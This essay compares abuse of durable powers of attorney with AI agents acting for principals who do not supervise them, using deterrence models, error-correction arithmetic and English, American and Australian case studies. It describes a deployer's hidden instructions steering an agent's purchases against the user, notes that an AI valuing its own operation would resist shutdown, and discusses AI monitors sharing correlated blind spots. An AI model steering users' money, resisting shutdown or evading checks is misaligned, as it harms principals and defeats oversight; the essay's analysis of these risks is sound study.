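# What abuse of powers of attorney predicts for AI agents whose principals do not supervise them

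## Powers of attorney, AI agents and principals who do not supervise

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another to act on their behalf. Statutes call the second person the agent, attorney or attorney-in-fact, who need not be a lawyer. The power is durable if it stays in force after the principal loses the mental capacity to manage money. The human agent can then pay bills, move savings and sell a house for somebody who may no longer be able to read a bank statement. In most American states, no court or official routinely looks at the transactions.

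AI agents are software systems, built on language models, that act towards a goal a user has set. They now buy things and send messages for people who may not be checking what the agents do. Some human agents have abused durable powers of attorney for as long as such powers have been common. What that history predicts for AI agents depends first on how closely the two arrangements resemble each other.

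### Making a durable power of attorney

A principal can make a valid power of attorney with few formalities. *Addressing Power of Attorney Abuse*, a study by Keilitz, Hannaford-Agor and Hann for the National Center for State Courts, found that the principal generally needs only to sign before a notary, and that no state registers the document except, in some places, for dealings in land. Many state statutes include a form, so a principal can do without a lawyer. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute from NCCUSL, the commission that drafts uniform laws for the American states, requires slightly less. The signature is enough, and a notary's acknowledgment creates a presumption that it is genuine. Since 1 August 2026, principals in Minnesota have also been able to make the document electronically, under a law described in the Minnesota Legislature's *Uniform Electronic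 Estate Planning Documents Act established*.

Under the uniform text, a power of attorney is durable unless the document states otherwise, and it takes effect on signing unless the principal picks a later trigger, such as a doctor's finding of incapacity. Many human agents therefore hold full authority while the principal is still well, and nobody has to record when the principal becomes unable to check on them.

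Durable powers of attorney, which remain in force after the principal loses capacity, are fairly recent. Under the common law of agency, a human agent's authority ended when the principal lost capacity. *The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships* (Boxx, 2001) explains that an agent acts at the principal's direction and that the principal can end the arrangement at any time. An incapacitated principal can neither direct nor dismiss the agent, so the courts treated the relationship as over. This made the power of attorney useless just when an ageing person most needed one. The main alternative was guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to manage the person's affairs, but families found it slow, intrusive and expensive.

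Virginia changed the rule by statute in 1954. Ten years later the uniform law commissioners proposed a much more cautious version. A judge had to approve the document, the principal had to list income and property in it, and the property had to stay below a small ceiling. The drafters warned that lifting the ceiling would call for "extensive safeguards". Only five states adopted the proposal, and most set the ceiling between $3,000 and $60,000. The Uniform Probate Code of 1969 instead followed Virginia's short text, which required no court approval and set no limit on property, a combination the earlier drafters had thought unsafe. This version spread, and by 1983 all fifty states had durable powers of some kind.

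### What the human agent owes, and to whom he answers

A human agent is a fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another person within the authority given. Public.Law's *Agent's duties*, which reproduces Colorado's enactment of the uniform wording, lists three duties that the document cannot remove:

- to act as the principal would reasonably expect, so far as the human agent actually knows those expectations, and otherwise in the principal's best interest;
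- to act in good faith, which the uniform text defines as honesty in fact;
- to stay within the scope of the authority granted.

Because of the order within the first duty, a human agent who knows that his mother always gave generously to her church should continue her gifts, even if a cautious financial adviser would stop them.

Unless the document changes these duties, a human agent must also act loyally for the principal's benefit, avoid conflicts of interest that would impair the agent's judgment, use ordinary care and competence, and keep records. A principal may excuse breaches in advance, but under NCCUSL's text this does not protect a human agent who acts dishonestly, with an improper motive or with reckless indifference to the principal's interest. Most human agents are relatives who own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit, and the uniform text allows an incidental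 benefit to an agent who acts carefully in the principal's best interest. States differ on this, and the Maine Legislature's *Agent's duties* instead applies the stricter standards for trustees.

Almost no mechanism exists for checking whether human agents fulfil these duties. Keilitz and colleagues found no routine oversight unless the document requires an accounting (a report of money received and spent), so detection depends on an observant relative, friend or carer. The human agent must keep records but has to show them only to people entitled to ask. In the Maine Legislature's text, these are the principal, a guardian or other fiduciary, a protective agency, a court and, after the principal's death, whoever represents the estate. The human agent then has 30 days to comply or to justify taking another 30. A worried sister with no formal role must first persuade a court or an agency to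 ask. NCCUSL made it harder for banks to refuse a power of attorney and, in return, relieved those who deal with the human agent of any need to investigate what he is doing.

Other arrangements for managing someone's property have at least nominal oversight. Whitton (2007), in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship*, points out that courts supervise guardians, although often badly for lack of money, and that the beneficiaries of a trust can challenge the trustee. Power-of-attorney statutes generally leave monitoring to the principal alone. She found a few exceptions, such as North Carolina, which then required yearly accounts to a court once the principal had lost capacity but let the principal waive them in the power of attorney.

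The principled argument for leaving agents under a power of attorney unsupervised is that a person with capacity may choose whom to trust, and the choice deserves respect after capacity has gone. Boxx argues more strongly on practical grounds that thorough monitoring would turn the power of attorney into a guardianship under another name, with the same cost and intrusion. In her account, legislators use fiduciary duties to "superimpose virtue in place of supervision". That can work only if the duties influence the person who owes them, through conscience or fear of a lawsuit.

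### Why the device is useful and easy to abuse

Durable powers of attorney are popular because they are cheap, private and broad, but these features also make them dangerous. Keeping the cost low often means that no lawyer meets the principal, so none can notice that she seems confused or that her nephew is answering for her. Relatives who might have objected do not see the document because it is private. And because the power is broad, one signature is enough to gain access to the bank account, the house and the pension.

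How often abuse happens is much less clear. Whitton reviewed three national surveys of lawyers, and in each, most respondents thought it uncommon. In one, 68% had no personal knowledge of a case; in another, 62% put misuse at 1% or less of the powers they had prepared or knew about. These are impressions from people who mostly see documents that a lawyer drafted, so they support little beyond the claim that abuse is uncommon among the powers lawyers see. Nobody had studied whether abuse is more frequent when the principal fills in a form alone, and no national system counted cases.

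Few writers on the subject want to abolish or heavily regulate powers of attorney. Almost all accept some abuse because the arrangement helps a great many families. The 16 specialists whom Keilitz and colleagues interviewed agreed that any remedy for abuse should keep powers of attorney inexpensive, accessible and outside the courts. Boxx worried that well-meant reforms were already making them less useful.

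### AI agents and the parties around them

An AI agent runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while an agent works through several steps towards a goal, calling other software, querying databases and carrying information from one task to the next. An agent asked to arrange a trip can search booking sites, compare prices against stored preferences and pay with a saved card. Some agents pause for approval before each action, and others complete the whole job unsupervised. The user may choose this setting, or a company may have chosen it before the user arrived.

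The user sets the goal and is normally the principal. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and the deployer is the company that offers the agent to users; sometimes one company is both. Third parties are the sellers, banks, hospitals and others that the agent deals with. A bank that deals with a human agent has seen the power of attorney and knows that somebody is acting for its customer. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that an AI agent presents credentials the user has shared with it, so the bank mistakes it for the user. The bank then cannot tell when a request goes beyond what the user delegated.

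An ordinary power of attorney has no party corresponding to an AI agent's developer or deployer. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a deployer can insert standing instructions that the user does not see, and that the model will generally follow them over the user's own. In the paper's example, a user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys it for $450 because the deployer has a deal with that seller. The user never learns of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

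The AI agent has breached no duty, because in law it is not an agent. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American case law, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other person consents. Software cannot consent, so the law treats it as an instrument of whoever is using it. Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that putting the duty on the software would achieve little, since software has neither legal personhood nor assets with which to pay a judgment. Riedl and Desai give the example of a human agent who may spend $100 and spends $150, and who can be personally liable for the extra $50. A program cannot owe such a debt, so the threat of one cannot restrain it.

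Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that the duty should fall on the companies, but doubt that existing law puts it there, since an agency relationship requires the principal to exercise direct control over what the agent does. They conclude that legislation or regulation is necessary. When they wrote in August 2026, the AI AGENT Act, a Senate proposal to stop agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense, was still a discussion draft. Riedl and Desai expect somewhat more from the courts, which they think may borrow from agency law when deciding who is liable for an AI agent's transactions. A power of attorney used to end when the principal became incapacitated and could no longer control the agent. Legislatures changed this by statute, which is a precedent for legislating for AI agents, although a court could order a human agent to pay and cannot do the same with an AI agent.

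### Three principals who do not supervise

Both works come close to comparing AI agents with powers of attorney, but they start from agency law in general, and much of what they propose needs a principal who is paying attention. Riedl and Desai rely partly on the bank's power to reverse a payment if the principal believes the agent overstepped. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. Someone with advanced dementia cannot dispute a payment or give consent. Other people who fail to supervise an AI agent are in a different position, and it helps to separate three cases.

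An incapacitated principal cannot check what her agent does. For example, an AI agent might pay the household bills of a woman with dementia, either because she set it up while she was well or because her daughter did so later. She cannot follow the payments, object to them or switch the agent off. The uniform text also counts people as incapacitated if they are missing, detained or unable to return to the United States, so the test is whether they can manage their affairs, whatever the cause.

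The inattentive principal is able to check what the agent does but does not. For example, a man lets an AI agent reorder his groceries and renew his subscriptions, and he has not opened the order history since spring. He can still check it at any time, and he probably will if he notices a large enough charge on his card.

An inexpert principal can check the work but cannot judge it. For example, a shopkeeper may read every line of a tax return that an AI agent prepared for her without knowing which deductions the law allows. Boxx describes the same problem in car repair, where customers are at the mechanic's mercy. She asks at what point such power over another person becomes a moral duty, but finds no sharp line. Unlike the woman with dementia, the shopkeeper can pay an accountant to review the work.

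Only the incapacitated principal closely matches the durable power of attorney, because only she has lost the ability to direct and dismiss her agent. The other two cases overlap with hers. Genasci Smith and colleagues remark that disclosure protects a consumer who has the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, but the grocery buyer is not giving it his attention and the shopkeeper lacks enough skill. People can also move from one case to another. Capacity tends to fade gradually, and a man who ignored his order history at 70 may be unable to understand it at 78, while the same AI agent still places the orders.

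### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from powers of attorney holds for AI agents only if the mechanism behind it is present in both. Human agents often abuse their power by moving the principal's money into their own accounts. An AI agent has no account, so those cases don't show that AI agents will embezzle. The law's experience with conflicts of interest is more likely to apply, because a deployer does have an account, and a commission from a hotel chain gives it a reason to steer the principal's spending. It is doubtful that lessons about missing paperwork apply, since an AI agent's actions can be logged automatically, while a human agent has to remember to keep receipts.

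Boxx attributes the typical human agent's good conduct to family duty, concern for the older relative and an interest in preserving an inheritance. An AI agent has no family tie to the principal and inherits nothing. If those motives explain why abuse is uncommon among the powers of attorney that lawyers see, the low rate there is no reason to expect a low rate among AI agents.

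## Why lost supervision matters, for one principal and for many

When family feeling does not restrain a human agent, the law relies largely on the agent's fear of getting caught. That fear is weaker when the principal can no longer see what the agent does. Economists have a standard account of this problem, which *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies to AI agents.

### Discretion that the principal cannot observe

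A principal appoints an agent because she lacks the time or skill to do a job herself. She cannot write instructions for every situation, so she must leave the agent some discretion, which he may use badly. Riedl and Desai give the example of a buyer who sends an agent to purchase 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, presents a bill for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The buyer receives the right goods at the price she expected, so the purchase looks the same to her as an honest one.

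Agency costs, as economists call them, include both the losses from such behaviour and what the principal spends on preventing it. A buyer who telephones the widget sellers to check their prices uses up the time she meant to save. An inexpert principal gains little from checking, and Kolt adds that even an expert cannot assess some decisions when they are made, because the information that would show whether an investment adviser's recommendation is sound, for example, may not exist yet. Complete supervision is therefore rare even when the principal is in good health.

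Fiduciary law makes up for incomplete supervision by threatening to hold the agent liable afterwards if he serves the principal badly. Robert Sitkoff, a legal scholar whom Kolt quotes, says that the "functional core of fiduciary obligation is deterrence". Kolt also cites Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel's comparison to bank robbery, which the state deters by punishing robbers rather than searching everyone who walks into a bank.

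Unlike a bank that has been robbed, however, the widget buyer does not know that she has overpaid. The threat of a penalty works only if somebody is likely to discover the wrong, and in an ordinary agency the likeliest person is the principal, who sees the bills and can ask questions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* that the principal's right of control presupposes that she can assess the agent's performance, instruct him and dismiss him throughout the relationship. The old common-law rule that incapacity ended the agency followed from the same assumption. Durable power of attorney statutes kept the penalties for disloyalty but let the agent's authority continue after the principal, who is the person most likely to invoke those penalties, can no longer supervise him.

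### Deterring a human agent

A simple model shows how much the principal's attention is worth. Suppose a human agent cares only about money and has the chance to take a sum *g* from the principal. If anyone catches him, he bears a total cost *L*, which includes repaying the money, any legal penalty and whatever he would have paid to avoid the disgrace. Let *a* be the chance that the principal notices and *b* the chance that an outsider does, such as a relative or a bank clerk. If the two chances are independent, the theft escapes both people with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The chance of getting caught is then:

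*p* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The agent steals when *g* is greater than *p* × *L*, because the theft then brings in more than it costs him on average.

The figures in this and later models are illustrations, chosen for easy arithmetic. Let *g* be $10,000 and *L* $25,000. While the principal is well, she has a 50% chance of noticing and outsiders have a 20% chance, so *p* is 0.6. The expected cost of stealing is $15,000, and the agent leaves the money alone. She then develops dementia and *a* falls to zero, while the agent's greed and the law stay the same. Now *p* is 0.2 and the expected cost is $5,000, so theft pays.

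The principal does not have to be very vigilant to prevent this. With these figures, a 25% chance that she notices is enough to make the agent's expected cost equal his gain. A principal who glances at her statements now and then may reach that level, but one who almost never looks will not. If *a* is 0.1, the expected cost is only $7,000, and the agent still steals. An inattentive principal can therefore be nearly as exposed to theft as an incapacitated one, although she can change that by starting to read her statements.

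Losing the principal's supervision matters less when other people are watching closely. Suppose two daughters and an accountant read the bank statements, so that *b* is 0.6. When the principal loses capacity, *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but the expected cost of stealing $10,000 is still $15,000, which is enough to deter the theft. The danger is greatest for people who live alone and have few visitors. The model probably understates their danger because it treats *a* and *b* as independent. Relatives often hear of a problem because the principal mentions that her account seems low. If she can no longer say so, *b* falls along with *a*. With *b* at 0.1, the expected cost of the same theft is only $2,500.

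Heavier penalties can compensate for poor detection, up to a point. If the agent has a 20% chance of getting caught, *L* has to exceed $50,000 to deter him from taking $10,000. Repayment alone never deters him, because if the most he can lose is the $10,000 he took, *p* × *L* is less than *g* unless detection is certain.

The model leaves out conscience, affection and self-deception, as when a son tells himself that he is only borrowing the money. It also does not estimate how often outsiders notice abuse, which can be learned only from audits and case files.

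### Why sellers and banks may not notice

Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting third parties, whom agency law also protects. The criticism is fair, and third parties also matter for detecting abuse, because sellers and banks see most of what an agent does with the principal's money.

Agency law gives these third parties little reason to investigate. Riedl and Desai explain that a seller can hold the principal to a contract if she allowed the agent to appear authorised, for example by giving him a job title and business cards. If the agent had no authority at all, the seller can sue him, so in either case the seller need not check the agent's authority first. Few businesses would risk dealing with agents without these rules, but the rules also mean that a seller who has been paid has no reason to ask whether the principal wanted the goods.

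Outsiders complain about an agent's mistakes when they lose by them. A principal who does not supervise the agent most needs outsiders to catch overpayments, but the recipient is the outsider least likely to object. Desai and Riedl recount how an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could have a discount. The airline refused to honour it, and the customer took the dispute to a tribunal and won. He had a reason to pursue the mistake because it cost him money. If the chatbot had been buying for the airline and had paid a supplier too much, the supplier would have had no such reason.

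### What remains when the agent is not greedy

The deterrence model depends on self-interest, so it does not fit an ordinary AI agent, which has no money of its own to gain or lose. Kolt finds that each of the usual remedies relies on something human agents care about. For example, bonuses work only on an agent who wants money, and social stigma works only on one who minds what others think. Kolt describes the evidence that AI agents can pursue interests of their own as limited, though growing.

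A developer could try to make the threat work by building an AI agent that valued its own funds. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver, who points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control. An AI agent that valued its continued operation would be no safer, because it would have a reason to resist being switched off.

The deployer, by contrast, has interests, so the deterrence model applies to it directly. In Riedl and Desai's example of the shopping agent that favours one seller, the user pays $25 more than necessary. If this happens in 10,000 purchases and the deployer receives the whole difference, it gains $250,000. One customer who finds out can claim back $25, which is too little to deter the deployer. Discovery becomes a serious threat only if a single case exposes the deployer to all 10,000 claims, or to publicity that drives customers away. Kolt cites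 research suggesting that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to their reputations.

Much of the harm from AI agents, however, may involve no motive. Kolt argues that the problem with AI agents is often competence, whereas with human agents it is usually motivation. A customer-service agent, for instance, may misstate a company's policy in a situation unlike those in its training. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The user, a *Washington Post* writer, noticed and wrote an article about it, but a user with dementia might have kept paying that price every week.

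Human agents make honest mistakes too, and lawmakers have found it hard to decide what to do about them. Boxx describes how the drafters of the cautious 1964 proposal for durable powers could not agree on a standard of liability, so they offered states three:

- liability only for intentional wrongdoing or fraud;
- the standard for other fiduciaries, but only for human agents who receive payment;
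- the standard for other fiduciaries for every human agent, unless the document provided otherwise.

Drafters who wanted to limit liability had unpaid relatives in mind. Under the most lenient option, a son who carelessly paid the wrong bills would face no penalty, and his mother would be protected only if somebody noticed and told him. The user of an AI agent is in much the same position as the mother, because no penalty makes the software more careful.

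### Correcting mistakes

A second use of supervision is therefore to stop errors that would otherwise continue. Suppose the principal loses a fixed amount each month from an error, and each month there is the same chance *q* that somebody notices and stops it. The error then lasts 1/*q* months on average, counting the month in which it is noticed, so the expected loss is the monthly loss divided by *q*.

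If a woman moves to a flat whose rent includes an emergency alarm, her AI agent might go on paying $300 a month for the old one. If she is well and has a 50% chance each month of spotting the duplicate, the error lasts two months on average and costs $600. If she has dementia and depends on an occasional visitor to look at her bank statement, the monthly chance may be 5%. The error then lasts 20 months on average and costs $6,000, and there is a 29% chance that the payments will still be going out after two years, having cost at least $7,200.

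This calculation doesn't assume that the agent is greedy, so the result is the same for a forgetful nephew and for an AI agent that has misread a contract. The lesson about correction therefore applies to AI agents even if the lesson about theft does not.

Late detection can deter theft, but mistakes have to be detected early if correcting them is to help the principal. A thief may hold back because he fears that an executor will go through the accounts after the principal's death. That review comes too late to help a principal whose AI agent has been paying for an unwanted alarm. After five years she has lost $18,000, and the executor can only record the loss or try to recover the money for her heirs. A quick monthly check is therefore more useful against mistakes than a thorough audit after the principal's death.

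Honest mistakes, however, should be easier to find than thefts, because a thief has a reason to disguise what he takes, perhaps as a gift or a repair bill. The duplicate alarm payment appears on the bank statement under the alarm company's name, so any visitor who knows about the new flat can recognise the mistake.

The visitor must also be able to act. Kolt notes that monitoring identifies problems but does not itself prevent or penalise them. A neighbour who spots the duplicate cannot log in to the AI agent and may be unable to get the alarm company to help. The model therefore depends on the chance that somebody notices the payment and has the authority to stop it, which may be much smaller than the chance that somebody notices it.

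Riedl and Desai are more optimistic about mistakes, because online commerce already contains automatic checks. Sellers' systems verify who is buying and whether the buyer can pay, so an AI agent that tried to spend beyond the user's credit limit would fail. Banks can often reverse a payment afterwards. In their later article, Desai and Riedl add that software may allow better monitoring than is possible between two people. These are good answers to the fear that an AI agent will make a single ruinous purchase, but they do much less to address small repeated losses. A monthly payment of $300 to a real company is within most people's credit limits, and a bank reverses it only after somebody complains. The automatic checks limit how much each error can cost but do not make anyone more likely to notice it.

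### One faulty agent serving 10,000 people

A human agent under a power of attorney typically looks after one relative. If 10,000 sons manage their mothers' money, each makes his own mistakes. A company, however, can copy a single trained AI system as often as it likes, and one platform can deal with billions of people, according to Anthony Aguirre and colleagues, whom Kolt quotes. A fault in the system can then affect everyone who uses it.

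Suppose an AI agent pays bills for 10,000 people who do not supervise it. After a faulty update, it overpays $300 for each of them on the first day of every month. The chance that a relative, a care home or anyone else reports a given person's case is only 0.05% per month. If the agent served just one person, the fault would practically never come to light, because the average wait for a report would be 2,000 months, or more than 160 years. With 10,000 people, the probability that nobody reports it in a given month is 0.9995 to the power of 10,000, or less than 1%. There is about a 99% chance of at least one report in the first month, but by then the agent has already overpaid $3 million.

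The outcome depends heavily on how many people the fault affects, as these illustrative figures show:

| People affected | Loss per month | Chance of a report in the first month | Average months to first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| 100 | $30,000 | 5% | 20 |
| 1,000 | $300,000 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | $3 million | 99% | 1 |

With many users, somebody is very likely to report the error, an advantage that a mother with one careless son doesn't have. But the report comes quickly only because many people are losing money at once. A fault that affects fewer people can do more damage to each of them. If only 100 of the agent's users have a supplier that triggers the error, the first report takes 20 months on average, and by then each has lost about $6,000.

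The report helps the other users only if someone recognises that their accounts have the same fault. In the example, about five reports arrive each month. A company that treats them as separate complaints might correct five accounts and leave the other 9,995 unchanged. After a year it would have corrected about 60 accounts, and the total loss would be almost $36 million. If staff look for a common cause once they have 20 similar complaints, about four months pass and the loss reaches $12 million. If an engineer traces the first complaint to the update and fixes the update, no further payments go wrong.

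That last outcome would be a real improvement on the power of attorney. A woman with dementia whom nobody visits would stop losing money because a stranger's daughter had noticed the error on a bank statement. But she benefits only if the same error also affects people whose accounts somebody checks. If the AI agent makes the error only when it reads care-home invoices, customers who check their own accounts never encounter it. Nor do they encounter the errors of an AI agent that a company sells only to people who cannot manage their money.

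### How far AI agents share their faults

The calculation assumes that one fault affects every user in the same way. This is reasonable within a single product, since every copy has the same underlying model and the same standing instructions from the deployer. But language models usually choose their output partly at random, and users' accounts differ, so a weakness common to all copies may cause an error for some users and never affect others. The smaller numbers in the table can therefore be more realistic than the largest.

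Products from different companies may also fail together, though this is less obvious. If their errors were independent, a fault would affect only one company's customers, and a second model could catch what the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that independence. It compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task screening job applicants' CVs. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

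*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues) found a similar trend using a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. The mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

This matters for any plan to replace the principal's supervision with a second AI agent. Kolt calls the idea promising but warns that the monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they watch. The formula for *p* holds only if the two observers notice things independently. Suppose an AI agent's work passes through two checkers, each of which misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors escape both. If they always miss the same errors, 20% escape, and the second checker adds nothing. If their misses are partly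 correlated, the figure is between 4% and 20%. A forgetful human visitor might add more protection than a better-informed model because she misses different errors.

Neither study tested AI agents paying bills, and working with exam questions and CVs is very different from managing bank accounts. Some of the agreement on wrong answers may come from questions whose official answer is mistaken, where the better models agree because they are right. Companies have also since replaced many of the models tested. An AI agent's errors can also come from the surrounding software, which differs between companies. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that a different provider's model makes independent mistakes, but not to expect the same billing error in every company's product.

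### A payee with 146 beneficiaries

Some human agents act for many people at once. The US Social Security Administration appoints representative payees to receive and spend benefits for people who cannot manage their own. Most payees are parents or other relatives, but some are institutions or social agencies. In *The Representative Payee Program* (2010), the Social Security Advisory Board describes a payee who misused $213,000 belonging to 146 beneficiaries. That is an average of about $1,460 each, which would seem modest to an investigator looking at only one case.

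A television newsmagazine reported the case in 2000, and Congress then held hearings. In 2004, four years after the broadcast, Congress passed a law requiring periodic visits to certain groups of payees and a study of how payees were using the money. The law covered payees who had nothing to do with the original case because legislators treated that case as a sign of a wider weakness.

Like the faulty AI agent, this payee affects many people and causes each a small loss. The motive may differ, since a payee's misuse can be deliberate, in which case the deterrence model applies. Serving more people increases what a dishonest payee can take, but also the chance that one of them has an observant relative. If, again as an illustration, each beneficiary's case has a 20% chance of exposing the theft, a payee who steals from 146 people is almost certain to be caught. If the chance is 0.1% each,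 because nearly all of them are alone, his overall chance of being caught is only about 14%. A payee who serves isolated people can therefore steal from many of them before he is likely to be caught.

A second case in the Social Security Advisory Board's account shows how one inquiry can help a whole group. For 34 years, a Texas company had sent men with intellectual disabilities to work in a poultry-processing plant in Iowa for about 40 cents an hour. The company was their employer, their landlord and the payee for their benefits, which reportedly averaged about $640 a month each. It reportedly took all but $60 to $70 of each man's total monthly income as charges for room, board and care. In February 2009 the sister of one of the men began asking questions. Inspectors came, the fire marshal closed the building, and all 21 residents moved to a licensed care facility. The Board notes that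 the accounting forms payees submit were not designed to uncover this kind of abuse.

The sister's questions helped the other 20 men because they all lived in one building, where an inspector could see everyone's living conditions. The users of an AI agent live in different towns, and their relatives have never met. Only the company that runs the agent, or perhaps a bank that handles many of the payments, receives complaints from many users, and someone there would have to compare them.

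## How abuse by human agents comes to light

A principal who cannot supervise her agent depends on somebody else to notice when money goes missing. The deterrence model shows why such detection matters, but not how often it happens. Court files and interviews show who reported the abuse, and why, but only in cases that somebody noticed. Finding out how much abuse goes unnoticed requires auditing people about whom nobody has complained.

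### Three routes into American courts

Keilitz and colleagues searched for American court decisions about the abuse of powers of attorney but found few, most of them about whether the document was valid. They learned more from 16 specialists, who included judges, lawyers, officials and academics. They found these specialists through snowball sampling, starting with people they knew and asking each one to recommend others. This method finds well-informed people quickly, but those people may know one another and share the same views. It also cannot show how many cases of abuse there are.

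According to most of the specialists, suspected abuse usually reaches a court in one of three ways:

- somebody challenges the power of attorney itself, or what the human agent has done with it;
- somebody asks the court to appoint a guardian, and the agent's conduct comes up in the proceedings;
- somebody complains to adult protective services, the public agency that looks into the mistreatment of vulnerable adults.

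Each route starts with a person who is already worried, but the specialists thought that judges could also recognise abuse in cases where nobody had mentioned a power of attorney. Suppose a care home sues a resident over unpaid fees. If she always used to pay her bills on time and the money for them has disappeared, the judge should ask who controls her accounts and whether that person has records of the spending. Frequent cash withdrawals are another warning sign, because they do not show what the money bought. Other signs are changes in who owns her house or receives her pension, and a companion who insists on speaking for her in court.

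None of these signs proves abuse. An adult child who uses a power of attorney to end a parent's marriage may be protecting the parent, or may simply dislike the spouse.

An unpaid care bill attracts attention because the care home loses money. A human agent who steals but keeps paying the care home avoids that attention, and so does an AI agent that pays every invoice on time, including incorrect ones.

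Suspected abuse may also never be investigated. One lawyer told Keilitz and colleagues that the public guardian's office in the lawyer's state, which protects incapacitated adults, could not itself demand an accounting from a human agent. It had to go through a judge or another agency, and its lawyers hesitated to do so because they feared complaints and sanctions. In one Florida court circuit, anyone can report suspected exploitation online. If the older person already has a guardian, the court's own monitor investigates immediately. If not, the court has no jurisdiction and can only pass the report to a state hotline.

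### Who complained in 34 English cases

In England and Wales, the Office of the Public Guardian registers lasting powers of attorney, the local equivalent of durable ones, and investigates complaints that human agents are misusing them. It can ask the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who lack mental capacity, to cancel the power. For *Exploring Financial Abuse as a Feature of Family Life*, Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues reviewed 63 of the court's cases from January to early November 2015, all available online, and selected 34 about managing money. One judge, Denzil Lush, heard 32 of the 34. Most of the principals had dementia, and 21 lived in care homes.

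The Public Guardian brought 18 of the 34 cases, relatives brought 13, local councils brought two, and a principal acting alone brought one. The researchers saw signs of possible financial misconduct in 18 of the 34 cases. The Public Guardian had brought 13 of those, relatives four, a council one, and a principal acting alone none.

The Public Guardian often learns of a problem from somebody else. Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues mention fellow agents, councils and unconnected whistle-blowers as sources in *Financial Abuse of People Lacking Mental Capacity*, a longer account of the same research. In one case, a 77-year-old woman with dementia had appointed two of her three children as her agents. They sold her home for £730,000, paid off one agent's mortgage and spent another £80,000 on building work at that agent's house. Only £7,000 remained in the mother's bank account. The elder brother,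 whom she had not appointed, reported the sale. Lush found that the two agents had taken "colossal advantage" of their position, but he would not put the elder brother in charge because he suspected him of wanting to save his inheritance and take revenge on his siblings.

The brother had something to lose from the sale, so his motives made him a poor replacement but a useful observer. In another case, a man's daughter or stepdaughter, who shared the power of attorney with her stepbrother, complained about how he was managing the money. The stepbrother had mixed it with his own and let the care-home fees fall behind. Lush called him "a hopeless attorney", while accepting that he might be affectionate and attentive.

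Officials discovered a third case almost by accident. Police had found a woman walking in the middle of the road late at night, and she was later reported missing. When the council offered to assess her care needs, her daughter mentioned that the woman had given the family £75,000. The council told the Public Guardian, who investigated. Lush found that the daughter had signed the cheques herself as her mother's agent. The other agent, the woman's son, was a party to the gifts, so neither child had a reason to report them.

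Family disputes featured in 23 of the 34 cases. They occurred in 14 of the 18 cases with signs of misconduct (78%) and in 9 of the other 16 (56%). Conflict may lead relatives to misuse money, or it may lead them to report what a more harmonious family would overlook. There are too few cases to tell these explanations apart, and all of them come from a court where families often take their disputes. An AI agent has no family rivals, but a relative of the principal who expects to inherit may still watch what it spends, though only if she can see the accounts.

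Unpaid fees were a more specific warning sign. Ten of the 21 care-home residents were in arrears, and eight of those ten cases showed signs of abuse. One son let his mother's fees fall £29,000 behind while charging her £400 a day for visiting her and managing her affairs. He argued that her estate needed no protection because he was the sole heir and the money was effectively his. But these cases had already reached a court. Abuse could be much less common among all care-home residents with overdue bills, since a family may be waiting for a house sale or for a decision on whether the health service will pay.

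Officials also raised false alarms. The court had appointed one man as his mother's deputy, a role for managing the affairs of somebody who has not arranged a power of attorney. His annual reports showed payments to himself and heavy spending on her house, and the Public Guardian applied to remove him. Lush accepted that the family was keeping the house because she was so proud of it, and approved the spending retrospectively. Another deputy had supplied no accounts for three years. He had left his partner's compensation award untouched, hoping it might one day pay for stem-cell treatment. The judge upheld his removal but was certain that he had taken nothing dishonestly.

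Accounts were missing in at least 12 of the 34 cases, and Lush treated this as grounds for suspicion and sometimes for removal. An investigator cannot tell from missing accounts whether the human agent stole the money or merely kept poor records. If an AI agent's actions are logged automatically, missing accounts will rarely give warning of a problem, and somebody will have to find it in the records.

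### Conflict and capacity in Queensland

McCawley (2006), in *Financial abuse and older people with impaired capacity*, analysed a larger set of files, 234 cases that the Guardianship and Administration Tribunal in Queensland, Australia, heard in 2002 and 2003. Unlike Dalley and colleagues, she did not limit her sample to disputes about money management, so she could compare cases of suspected abuse with other cases. She identified suspected financial abuse in 60 files, about 26%.

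People commonly applied to the tribunal after the abuse had happened. Odd behaviour or a conflict had usually made them pay closer attention to the older person. The abusers were mainly close relatives, particularly adult children, and some used an enduring power of attorney, the Australian version of a durable power of attorney, to take the person's money. McCawley noted that others caused harm inadvertently because they did not know how to manage someone else's property.

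Suspected abuse occurred regardless of the older person's age, sex, marital status or type of impairment, and both in care homes and in the community. It depended on whether the abuser had access to the assets, rather than to the person. This supports part of the comparison with AI agents, which can have complete access to a bank account without meeting its owner, but it doesn't show whether they would misuse that access.

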